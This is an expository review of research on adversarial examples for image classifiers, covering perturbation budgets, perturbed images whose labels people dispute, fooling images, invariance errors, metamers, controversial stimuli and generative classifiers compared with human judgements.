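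Networks that better match human vision would find smaller changes that affect people's judgements. Yuan and colleagues fitted a network to the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues report that both people and monkeys responded to these pictures as predicted, though the changes were not subtle. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) fits networks to individual people as well as to a group. The researchers made images that lie between two classes for a network, such as bird and monkey, and collected people's answers. Training on the group's answers improved the network's predictions by about 4%, and training on one person's answers added about 2%. The researchers then used such models to make images meant to steer particular participants' answers.

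Until such substitutes improve, the fairest comparison available is to test people and a network on images made to fool a different network. Gaziv and colleagues showed their images to a second robust network, trained separately from the one they had attacked, and found that people needed perturbations about twice as large for the same disruption. At a perturbation size of 2/255, the gap was far wider, with people at 52% and the test network at 85.3%. Both comparisons are still biased in people's favour, because the second network is much more similar to the attacked one than a brain is.

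## Perturbed images whose correct label is in doubt

When a perturbation within the budget changes what people see in an image, scoring a classifier against the original label is no longer fair. Researchers have found cases on CIFAR-10 where this scoring makes a classifier look weaker than it is, and cases on MNIST where it hides the classifier's errors.

### A predicted ceiling on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more scale would close the gap between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The group trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, in more than 200 runs. They then fitted a formula, called a scaling law, to the results:

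L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

L is the TRADES loss on test images, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. The group converted loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their own networks:

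accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

A loss of 0.48 gives an accuracy of about 90%, the predicted plateau. The quality of the synthetic images affects E. For one of the best generators the group used, E is 0.56 and the plateau is about 84%.

Progress towards the plateau is very slow because the exponents are small. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The computing needed for training grows with the number of parameters times the number of images, so halving both terms takes more than 350 times as much. This is why the group estimates that reaching human level would take 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

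The plateau is extrapolated far beyond the group's results. By their conversion, their best network's accuracy corresponds to a loss of about 0.7, well above the plateau's 0.48. Another formula they fitted to the same kind of data gives E = 0.52, which puts the plateau at about 87%. Both formulas describe only WideResNets trained in one particular way, so a better design or training method could change the forecast.

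### Images that no longer show their class

If the plateau is real, it may be because some perturbed images no longer show the class their label names. Bartoldson and colleagues checked the 2,629 test images that their network, which was 73.71% accurate under AutoAttack, got wrong. Three people sorted the perturbed images into the ten classes, marked their confidence as low or high, and then did the same for the unaltered versions. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the perturbed images than on the originals, and each person's was at least 21% lower. GPT-4 also classified the perturbed images and got 44% of them right.

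The group counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges named its original class, or if one judge did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most judges gave the same wrong answer as the network. The perturbations had added features of birds, deer or dogs to these images. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

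Removing the invalid images leaves 9,273, of which the network classified 7,371 correctly, so its accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. On average, people correctly classified about 1,675 of the 2,629 images that the network got wrong. If we assume they would also classify the other 7,371 correctly, human accuracy is 90.46% on all the images and 96.46% without the invalid ones.

The human accuracy of 90.46% is close to the predicted plateau but too uncertain to confirm it. All three participants belonged to the research team. They never saw the other 7,371 images, and if they had classified 95% of those correctly, their overall accuracy would have been about 87%. The attack also targeted the network, so the figure does not measure how well people would do against perturbations designed to fool them.

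The count of invalid images is also uncertain. The people misnamed some of the unaltered photographs, and the rule doesn't account for pictures that were unclear before the attack. The network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images even without an attack. The group also screened only the network's failures, so the correction could only raise its score. If the network kept the label "horse" on an image that people would call a dog after the attack, the image still counted as a success.

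Attacks used in training can also put an image's correct label in doubt. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like something between a horse and a dog after a ten-step training attack. Adversarial training would teach the network to call this image a horse.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with independent judges. The closest check is an informal one reported in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. In November 2024, the note's author, Stanislav Fort, showed a lecture audience two perturbed images with a short list of possible answers. The audience agreed with the attacked model that the picture of a house showed a road and that a picture of the sea showed a mountain. Two chosen examples cannot show how common such images are.

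The note is mainly about a programming error that produced far more obvious failures. In an earlier attack on the same defence, each round started from the previous round's perturbed image instead of the original. The perturbation grew by up to 8/255 per round and could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds, which obscured the original picture with noise. The attack's developers acknowledged the mistake.

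### Confident answers to meaningless patterns

An image can also get a confident answer from a network when people see no object in it at all. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, called these fooling images and produced them with an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Start with a collection of random images.
2. Pick one, change it at random and show it to the network.
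3. If the network gives the new image a higher score for some class than any earlier image had, keep it as the best image for that class.
4. Repeat for thousands of rounds.

In one version, the algorithm changed pixel values directly. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced an image of static for each of the ten digits that a digit classifier labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The method worked less well on AlexNet, which has 1,000 classes. After 20,000 generations, median confidence was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence.

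In the other version, a small program computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. AlexNet's median confidence in these images reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The images often contained a real feature of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball", but not the object's shape. Many repeated one feature, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects.

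They also added a "fooling image" class and retrained the digit classifier with it. The retrained network recognised the old fooling images, but the algorithm soon found new ones, even after many rounds of retraining.

A standard adversarial test set would not reveal a network's weakness to fooling images. These images start from noise or a random pattern, so they have no original label to compare with the network's answer.

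### Networks that ignore a change of object

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, completely changed the object in a photograph without changing a network's output. They built an invertible network, which turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image has pixel values and can turn the list back into the image. For ImageNet, the first 1,000 numbers are the class scores, z_s. The classifier does not use the rest, z_n, which would be 149,528 numbers for a 224 × 224 photograph.

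The researchers took z_s from one photograph and z_n from another, then ran the network F backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n).

The result looks like the second photograph, but the network gives it exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. The network was otherwise an ordinary classifier, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5%, between those of two common designs. A gradient search produced similar images for ResNet-152, which is not invertible, but the scores matched only approximately.

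Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the evidence. If background colour is enough to identify a class in the training photographs, also learning the animal's shape reduces the loss very little. To fix this, they trained a second classifier to predict the label from z_n, and trained the main network to make that impossible, which pushes class information into z_s.

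### The trade-off on handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues studied what happens when such a change of object fits within the perturbation budget. They distinguish two errors. In a sensitivity error, the classifier changes its answer although people would not. In an invariance error, people change their answer but the classifier does not:

f(x*) = f(x),  O(x*) ≠ O(x)  and  ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε,

where O is again the label people would give. They exclude images that people can't label at all, so fooling images do not count.

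A pixel budget can force a choice between the two errors. Suppose changes of up to 0.3 per pixel can turn a particular 3 into a 5. Moving the same 3 sideways by one pixel leaves it a 3 but changes some pixels from black to white, a difference of almost 1. A network that keeps its label under all changes of up to 0.25 per pixel may still misread the shifted digit. If the budget is raised enough to include the shift, a network that keeps its label under every allowed change must also call the 5 a 3.

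To find invariance errors, the group took a test digit, searched the training set for similar digits of other classes, and rotated or shifted these slightly to match it. They then altered the test digit to resemble the closest match, within the budget. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave it the same new label.

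| Largest change per pixel | Automatic search | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The difference in the second row shows how much the automatic search missed. All the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so confusion about the originals explains almost none of these changes.

The group then tested several networks on the digits whose human label had changed. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, which is usual for MNIST, an undefended network agreed with the new human labels 33% of the time, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues always kept the original label, as it had been trained to do. When the group trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, those with larger budgets resisted ordinary attacks better but agreed with people less often on the altered digits. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial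 Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had reported the same weakness in robust classifiers.

Even a correct proof of robustness did not prevent invariance errors. One MNIST network had a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time and the human label 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

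Such a network can still do well on the ordinary test set because MNIST contains patterns that help to predict the label and are harder to change than the digit. Tramèr and colleagues' example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps to identify an 8. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 rarely moves a pixel across 0.5, and the count barely changes when an attack turns the 8 into another digit. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks rely less on such patterns. When the attack could make large changes, however, these networks still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

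These results concern digits and very large budgets. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off on photographs, but say it is not yet visible there because networks are not robust enough. They cite some warning signs at larger budgets than usual. A perturbation of 16/255 can make a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain with a cat printed on it, and ImageNet has classes for both cats and shower curtains. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images with changes of 25/255. Some researchers have nevertheless tried to train CIFAR-10 networks to be robust to changes of 32/255.

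### Large perturbations that leave the answer unchanged

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) sets a minimum L2 size for the perturbation instead of the usual maximum, and requires the network to keep its correct answer. The search lowers the loss for the original label and moves the perturbed image further away whenever it comes too close to the original. On CIFAR-10, the images become coloured noise, but the attacked ResNet-18 still gives the original label with almost 100% confidence.

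Borji estimated what people would recognise mainly by testing other networks, and added a pilot with five people, who could answer "cannot tell". For comparison, Borji also tested the networks and the people on images with random noise of the same length as the adversarial perturbations. The table gives the percentage of images that the networks and the people labelled correctly.

| | Unaltered | L2 length 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
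|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked ResNet-18, perturbed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-11, perturbed | 93 | 96.5 | 80 | 64 | 48.5 |
| VGG-11, random noise | 93 | 54 | 20 | 15 | 14.5 |
| Five people, perturbed | 85 | 88 | 63 | 37 | 8 |
| Five people, random noise | 85 | 81 | 50 | 44 | 5 |

The pilot supports the main claim that the network stays confident about images people can't recognise. At a length of 16, people chose "cannot tell" for 83% of the images, though from only 12 answers. Borji also argues that on CIFAR-10 the gap depends on the structure of the perturbation and not just its size, because VGG-11 is much more accurate on the perturbed images than on images with random noise. People didn't clearly show this difference. At a length of 8 they did slightly better with the noise, but the samples are too small to show whether the two conditions differ. VGG-11 is evidently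 a poor substitute for people here, so this part of the argument needs a larger human study.

The five people correctly labelled only 85% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images. This makes it less likely that Bartoldson and colleagues' judges would have labelled all 7,371 unseen images correctly.

Adversarial training gave no protection. A network with 45% robust accuracy kept its prediction just as reliably as an undefended one. These perturbations are far larger than the usual 8/255 budget allows (an L2 length of at most 1.74), so the result doesn't make existing robustness scores wrong. It shows a different fault, because a classifier with ten possible answers can indicate doubt only through lower confidence, and here its confidence did not fall.

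### Why pixel distances mislead

A norm measures how much pixel values change, regardless of what the pixels show. Shifting an image slightly therefore counts as a large perturbation. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that removing a few important edges can change what people see even though the norm of the change is small. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise with the same norm leaves the bird recognizable.

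Images from different classes can be closer together in L2 distance than two versions of the same image. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) found a 7 and a 9 in MNIST with an L2 distance of 3.21. Changing all 784 pixels of the 7 by 0.3, the usual L-infinity budget, would give an L2 distance of 8.4. The L-infinity norm separates this pair better, because at least one pixel differs by 0.996, well over that budget. This is one reason to prefer it when assuming that a perturbed image keeps its original label, although the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues show that it also fails.

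Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any norm of this family matches what people notice. Participants increased a perturbation step by step until a photograph looked just noticeably different. If a perturbation changes s values by the same amount a, its p-norm is

a · s^(1/p).

Two patterns that change the same number of values should therefore become visible at the same a, whatever p is. The researchers changed 288 red values in a photograph of a cat. The median participant noticed a change of 62 steps out of 255 when the pixels were scattered at random, and 37 steps when they were around the cat's eyes. No choice of p can account for this difference. Among the measures they tested, the norm with p = 3 came closest to the results of the 42 attentive participants.

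Sen and colleagues also rejected several alternatives, including structural similarity (a common measure of image quality) and distances inside a neural network. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) also finds norms unsuitable, but recommends replacing them with image-quality measures. The Scooter results are evidence against relying on these measures, since automatic quality measures ranked the six attacks almost in the reverse order of people's ratings.

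Most of these studies measure whether people notice a change. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants similarly tried to pick out perturbed photographs of birds at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Such tests do not show the budget at which people would change the label.

### Human screening, better distances and budgets for each image

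The most direct solution is to have people check the images. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing those that people find deceptive or ambiguous, but people would have to check a new set of adversarial images for each new network. If each of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench failed on 2,629 images, people would have to check more than 250,000, and most of those networks fail on more than 2,629. Fazlija and colleagues needed hundreds of participants for a far smaller collection, and argue that earlier human checks of such attacks were too small to give statistically significant results.

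A fair screening would also have to cover images on which the network kept its answer, because some of those answers can be invariance errors. Testers could score the network against the new label where people agree on one, and discard only the images on which people disagree or see nothing recognisable.

Researchers could instead replace the pixel norm with a distance that follows human judgement. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 people picked the five images closest to an original from a set of up to 20. Their choices were consistent with one another but differed from the ranking by the L1 norm, so people share a sense of similarity that a distance could try to match. However, Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Under a perfect distance, any image of a cat would be closer to other images of cats than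 to images of any other class, so a program could label a new image correctly by storing one labelled example of each class and finding the nearest. An imperfect distance could still improve on pixel norms, but if it relies on a neural network, an attacker may be able to fool that network as well.

A third proposal is to set the budget separately for each image. For an image x with label y, the smallest change that gives it a different recognisable class has size

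ε*(x) = min{‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) is a class other than y}.

A tester who kept the budget below ε*(x) would avoid changing the image into another class, though some images might still become unrecognisable. But someone would first have to find ε*(x). A person who turns a 3 into a 5 with changes of 0.3 proves that ε*(x) is at most 0.3. If the person fails with changes of 0.2, ε*(x) could still be 0.2 or less, because a more skilful editor might succeed.

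Smaller budgets also leave larger harmless changes untested, such as a digit moved sideways by one pixel, and they do not fully remove invariance errors. Tramèr and colleagues found that even MNIST networks trained with budgets below 0.1 made more of these errors than undefended networks when tested on digits that people had relabelled after larger changes.

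## Whether robust classifiers draw categories where people do

Robust accuracy measures whether a classifier still labels images correctly when they differ only slightly from a test photograph, not whether it sorts all other images into the same categories as people do. Several experiments suggest that adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision, but a November 2026 study found that highly robust ImageNet networks put many images in different categories than people do.

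### Gradients and metamers

The slope of the loss with respect to each colour value in an image can be plotted as a picture. For an ordinary network this picture looks like noise, but Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues found in 2019 that for an adversarially trained network it follows the outlines of the object. Changing a robust network's answer therefore tends to require changes that people can see. This fits the later finding that perturbations made to fool such networks can change which animal people name.

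Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested networks with the opposite of adversarial images, called metamers. A metamer produces the same activity in the network as a photograph, but may look quite different to people. The group made metamers as follows:

1. Show the network a photograph and record the activity of one layer.
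2. Start again from an image of random noise.
3. Follow the gradient that brings the layer's activity closer to the recorded activity.
4. Keep the result only if the match is far closer than for two random photographs and the network gives both images the same label.

Participants then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. If a network ignored only the differences that people ignore, they would recognise every one.

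People recognised metamers from the early layers of ordinary networks but did little better than guessing on last-layer metamers, many of which look like noise. Adversarial training made the late-layer metamers easier to recognise for all five networks the group first tested, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. For every network, people still found late-layer metamers harder to recognise than photographs.

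Greater robustness did not reliably make metamers more recognisable. Across 26 networks the correlation between the two was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, but the metamers of one were much more recognisable.

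Other networks also usually failed to recognise the metamers that people could not. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network is insensitive to some differences that both people and other networks detect, and that adversarial training makes it sensitive to some of them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. Late-layer metamers of single networks were unrecognisable, but a search that switched between several networks every few steps could produce recognisable ones.

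### Steering neurons in monkeys

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a robust ResNet-50 to control neurons in macaques. They recorded from about ten sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects, while the monkeys viewed more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted the network to the recordings and used PGD to design perturbations to raise activity at chosen sites. The next day, the perturbations raised activity in the intended direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal responses, about two and a half times the unintended change. The effect was smaller and less precise than the network had predicted.

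The perturbations were nearly invisible to the researchers, so small changes to an image can strongly affect a primate's visual system. The monkeys did not report what they saw, so their perception may not have changed. The experiment also did not include an ordinary network for comparison.

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, found that an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 predicted the responses of monkeys' IT neurons to photographs about equally well. The group then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from images that should suppress a neuron to images that should excite it. The correlation between intended and measured responses was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the ordinary one in the first monkey, and 0.711 and 0.308 in the second. These averages cover only five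 recording sites per monkey, but Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports a similar advantage for adversarially trained networks across ten networks and five macaques.

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how two networks can predict a neuron's responses equally well but differ in how well they can be used to control them. Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse pattern, whose strength varies across photographs with a standard deviation of 10. A fine pattern varies by only 0.1. The correct weights for the two patterns are 1 and 0, but the fitted model has 1 and 3. Its predictions on photographs still correlate with the neuron's responses at above 0.999, because the fine pattern varies so little. But altering an image along the model's weights mostly changes the fine pattern, so the neuron's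 response changes by only a tenth of the predicted amount.

### Images on which two models disagree

The same problem affects comparisons of categories, because accurate classifiers mostly agree with people, and with one another, on ordinary photographs. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore searched for images on which two models confidently disagree. In its simplest form, their score for an image x, a pair of models A and B, and a pair of classes a and b is

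min{p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x)}.

If model A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and model B gives "horse" 0.8, the score is 0.8, the lower of the two. The score is high only if both models are confident, and then at least one must be wrong. People judge the finished image, so the search works without assuming that a perturbation leaves the human label unchanged.

On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, images that made two ordinary networks disagree usually looked meaningless. When an ordinary network disagreed with a robust one, people tended to agree with the robust one. Images that made two robust networks disagree, however, often contained nothing people could recognise. Such images reveal a fault in both networks, but they provide little evidence of where people would draw the line between two objects.

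### The search of November 2026

Reznik and colleagues avoided unrecognisable images by searching among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet classes. They chose four robust classifiers: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. All four were adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and their robust accuracies ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

BigGAN turns a list of random numbers and a choice of class into a picture. The search adjusted 128 random numbers and two more that set the mixture of two classes, such as lion and race car. For classifiers f and g with target classes A and B, it minimised

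−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x).

If both classifiers give their targets a probability of 0.9, this sum is about 0.21. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.1, it is 2.31, so the search cannot succeed without a high probability from both. In each of up to 500 rounds, an evolutionary algorithm generated 22 candidates, scored them and moved towards the better ones. It used only the classifiers' outputs, so masked gradients could not affect the search.

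The four classifiers form six pairs, and eight ImageNet classes give 56 ordered pairs of targets. The group kept the three best images for each combination, or 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 in total. On every image, each classifier in the pair gave a higher score to its own target than to the other's.

Sixty people judged 168 images each, so each image received ten judgements. They chose between the two target classes, with no time limit, and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how well each predictor matched individual people's choices.

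| Predictor | Agreement with a person's choice |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on images made against them | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four, on images made against two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, on all images | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| One other person | 81.3% |
| The majority of the nine other people | 85.9% |

The last row is a lower estimate of the noise ceiling for all the images. For the images made against each of the four classifiers, the estimate was between 85.0% and 86.8%.

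### Why the four classifiers average 50%

The design forces the average agreement in the first row to be 50%, however much or little the robust classifiers have in common with people. Every image has two possible answers, one from each classifier in the pair, so whichever answer a person chooses matches exactly one of the two classifiers.

The design allows people to side with one classifier more often than the others. If Swin-L had categorised images as people do, people would have sided with it against each of the other three. Reznik and colleagues simulated this case for each classifier in turn, and the simulated people sided with the matching classifier 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. The other three would then have averaged about 38%. In the real experiment, the split within a pair was never more uneven than 57.9% to 42.1%, and no pair's split differed significantly from equal.

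The search found confident disagreements in all six pairs of classifiers, so at most one of the four could match people's categories throughout. No classifier did better than the others, and this even split is evidence that none of them shares people's categories throughout.

The same arithmetic prevents all four classifiers from scoring well on any subset of the images. Even where people agreed or were certain, no classifier did much better than the others. The classifiers' agreement with people ranged from 45.3% to 54.5% on images that all ten people labelled alike, and from 48.0% to 52.6% on answers that people marked as certain.

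A second score also counts how strongly people and classifiers preferred their answers. It runs from −1 to 1, and the design does not force its average to be zero, because one classifier's preference can be weak where the other's is strong. ConvNeXt-L (0.148) and ResNet-101 (0.102) scored slightly but significantly above zero, while the scores for Swin-L and ViT-B were not significantly different from zero.

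### The 17 classifiers outside the search

The general claim about robust classifiers rests on 17 other networks from RobustBench, which the group did not use to make or select the images, so the design did not fix their scores. On average, these networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less than people agreed with one another. Pairs of these networks agreed with each other 67.2% of the time.

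The 67.3% figure applies to images chosen because two robust networks disagreed about them, and several of the 17 networks have designs similar to those two. Agreement on ordinary photographs would be much higher. The comparison also favours people, because nobody searched for images on which two particular people disagree. People had to choose between two labels, so their agreement doesn't prove that they would have used either label unprompted.

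Robust accuracy did not predict agreement with people, and neither did clean accuracy or the number of parameters (correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15). With only 17 networks, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. Still, the result agrees with that of Feather and colleagues, who used a different test and a larger set of networks.

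The study did not include ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training narrows the gap, though the earlier experiments suggest it does. The new result is that a considerable gap remains among networks near the top of the leaderboard.

### Robustness near photographs and categories elsewhere

Reznik and colleagues reconcile their results with the earlier evidence by noting that adversarial training fixes a network's answer only within the budget around each training photograph. Nearly all the space between two photographs lies outside every budget, so the training objective does not directly constrain where the boundaries run there. Salvatore and colleagues likewise found that even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks confidently accept a vast range of images that people would not.

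Adversarial training has effects beyond its budget, since the perturbations that changed most people's answers in 2023 were ten times as large as the training budget. But those perturbations came from a network trained with an L2 budget, and L-infinity networks had much weaker effects. The November 2026 study used only L-infinity networks. Networks trained with L2 budgets might match people better, and Reznik and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to other kinds of robustness.

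### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns p(c | x), the probability of a class given the image. A generative classifier learns p(x | c), how probable the image would be if it showed that class, and picks the class that makes the image most probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that this might help because a generative model has to account for the whole image, not just a few features that happen to predict the label.

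Golan and colleagues found some support for this idea. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in each of 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. A generative model with a separate network for each digit predicted their ratings best. On CIFAR-10, with 60 people and seven models, the best predictor was JEM-20, which combines ordinary and generative training. No model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment.

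However, the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence against adversarial training. JEM-20 predicted human judgements better than the two robust networks did across all the images, but the difference was not significant on the controversial images alone. An ordinary network first trained on ImageNet gave the best predictions for unaltered photographs.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned much larger text-to-image models into classifiers. For a diffusion model, they added noise to the test image and had the model remove it once for every class, with the prompt "A bad photo of a dog", "A bad photo of a clock" and so on. The answer is the class whose reconstruction comes closest to the original:

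argmin_c E[w_t · ‖x − x̂(x_t, c)‖₂²].

Here x_t is the image with noise level t, x̂ is the reconstruction for class c, and w_t is the weight given to that noise level.

They compared these classifiers with data from 90 people on 17 sets of unusual images, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs. One set combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a dog covered in clocks. Shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape, out of all answers that follow either the shape or the texture. Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same images. If both are right 80% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images by chance. If this actually happens on 78% of images, their error consistency is (78 − 68)/(100 − 68), or 0.31. Between people it is about 0.39, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*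 (2026).

| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen, generative | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion, generative | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti, generative | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B, ordinary training | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

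The generative classifiers come close to people's shape bias of 96%. But this measure leaves out answers that match neither object. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model can therefore score well by classifying a few images by shape and giving nonsense answers for the rest. In the last row of the table, adding noise raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21% to 78% but lowered both its accuracy and its error consistency. Feather and colleagues found that training networks to rely less on texture did not make the networks' metamers more recognisable.

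Imagen's error consistency of 0.31 is better evidence, although still below the human level. The generative classifiers were also much worse than people at recognising rotated objects. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) notes that researchers still don't understand well how these classifiers reach their decisions.

None of these 17 image sets came from a search for disagreements, so they test generative classifiers less severely than the November 2026 study tested robust ones. Reznik and colleagues say that no one has yet run such a test at ImageNet scale. Their search needs only class scores, so it would work on a diffusion classifier, but it would take a very large amount of computation. A single run can score 11,000 candidate images, and with 1,000 classes each candidate would need at least 1,000 reconstructions.
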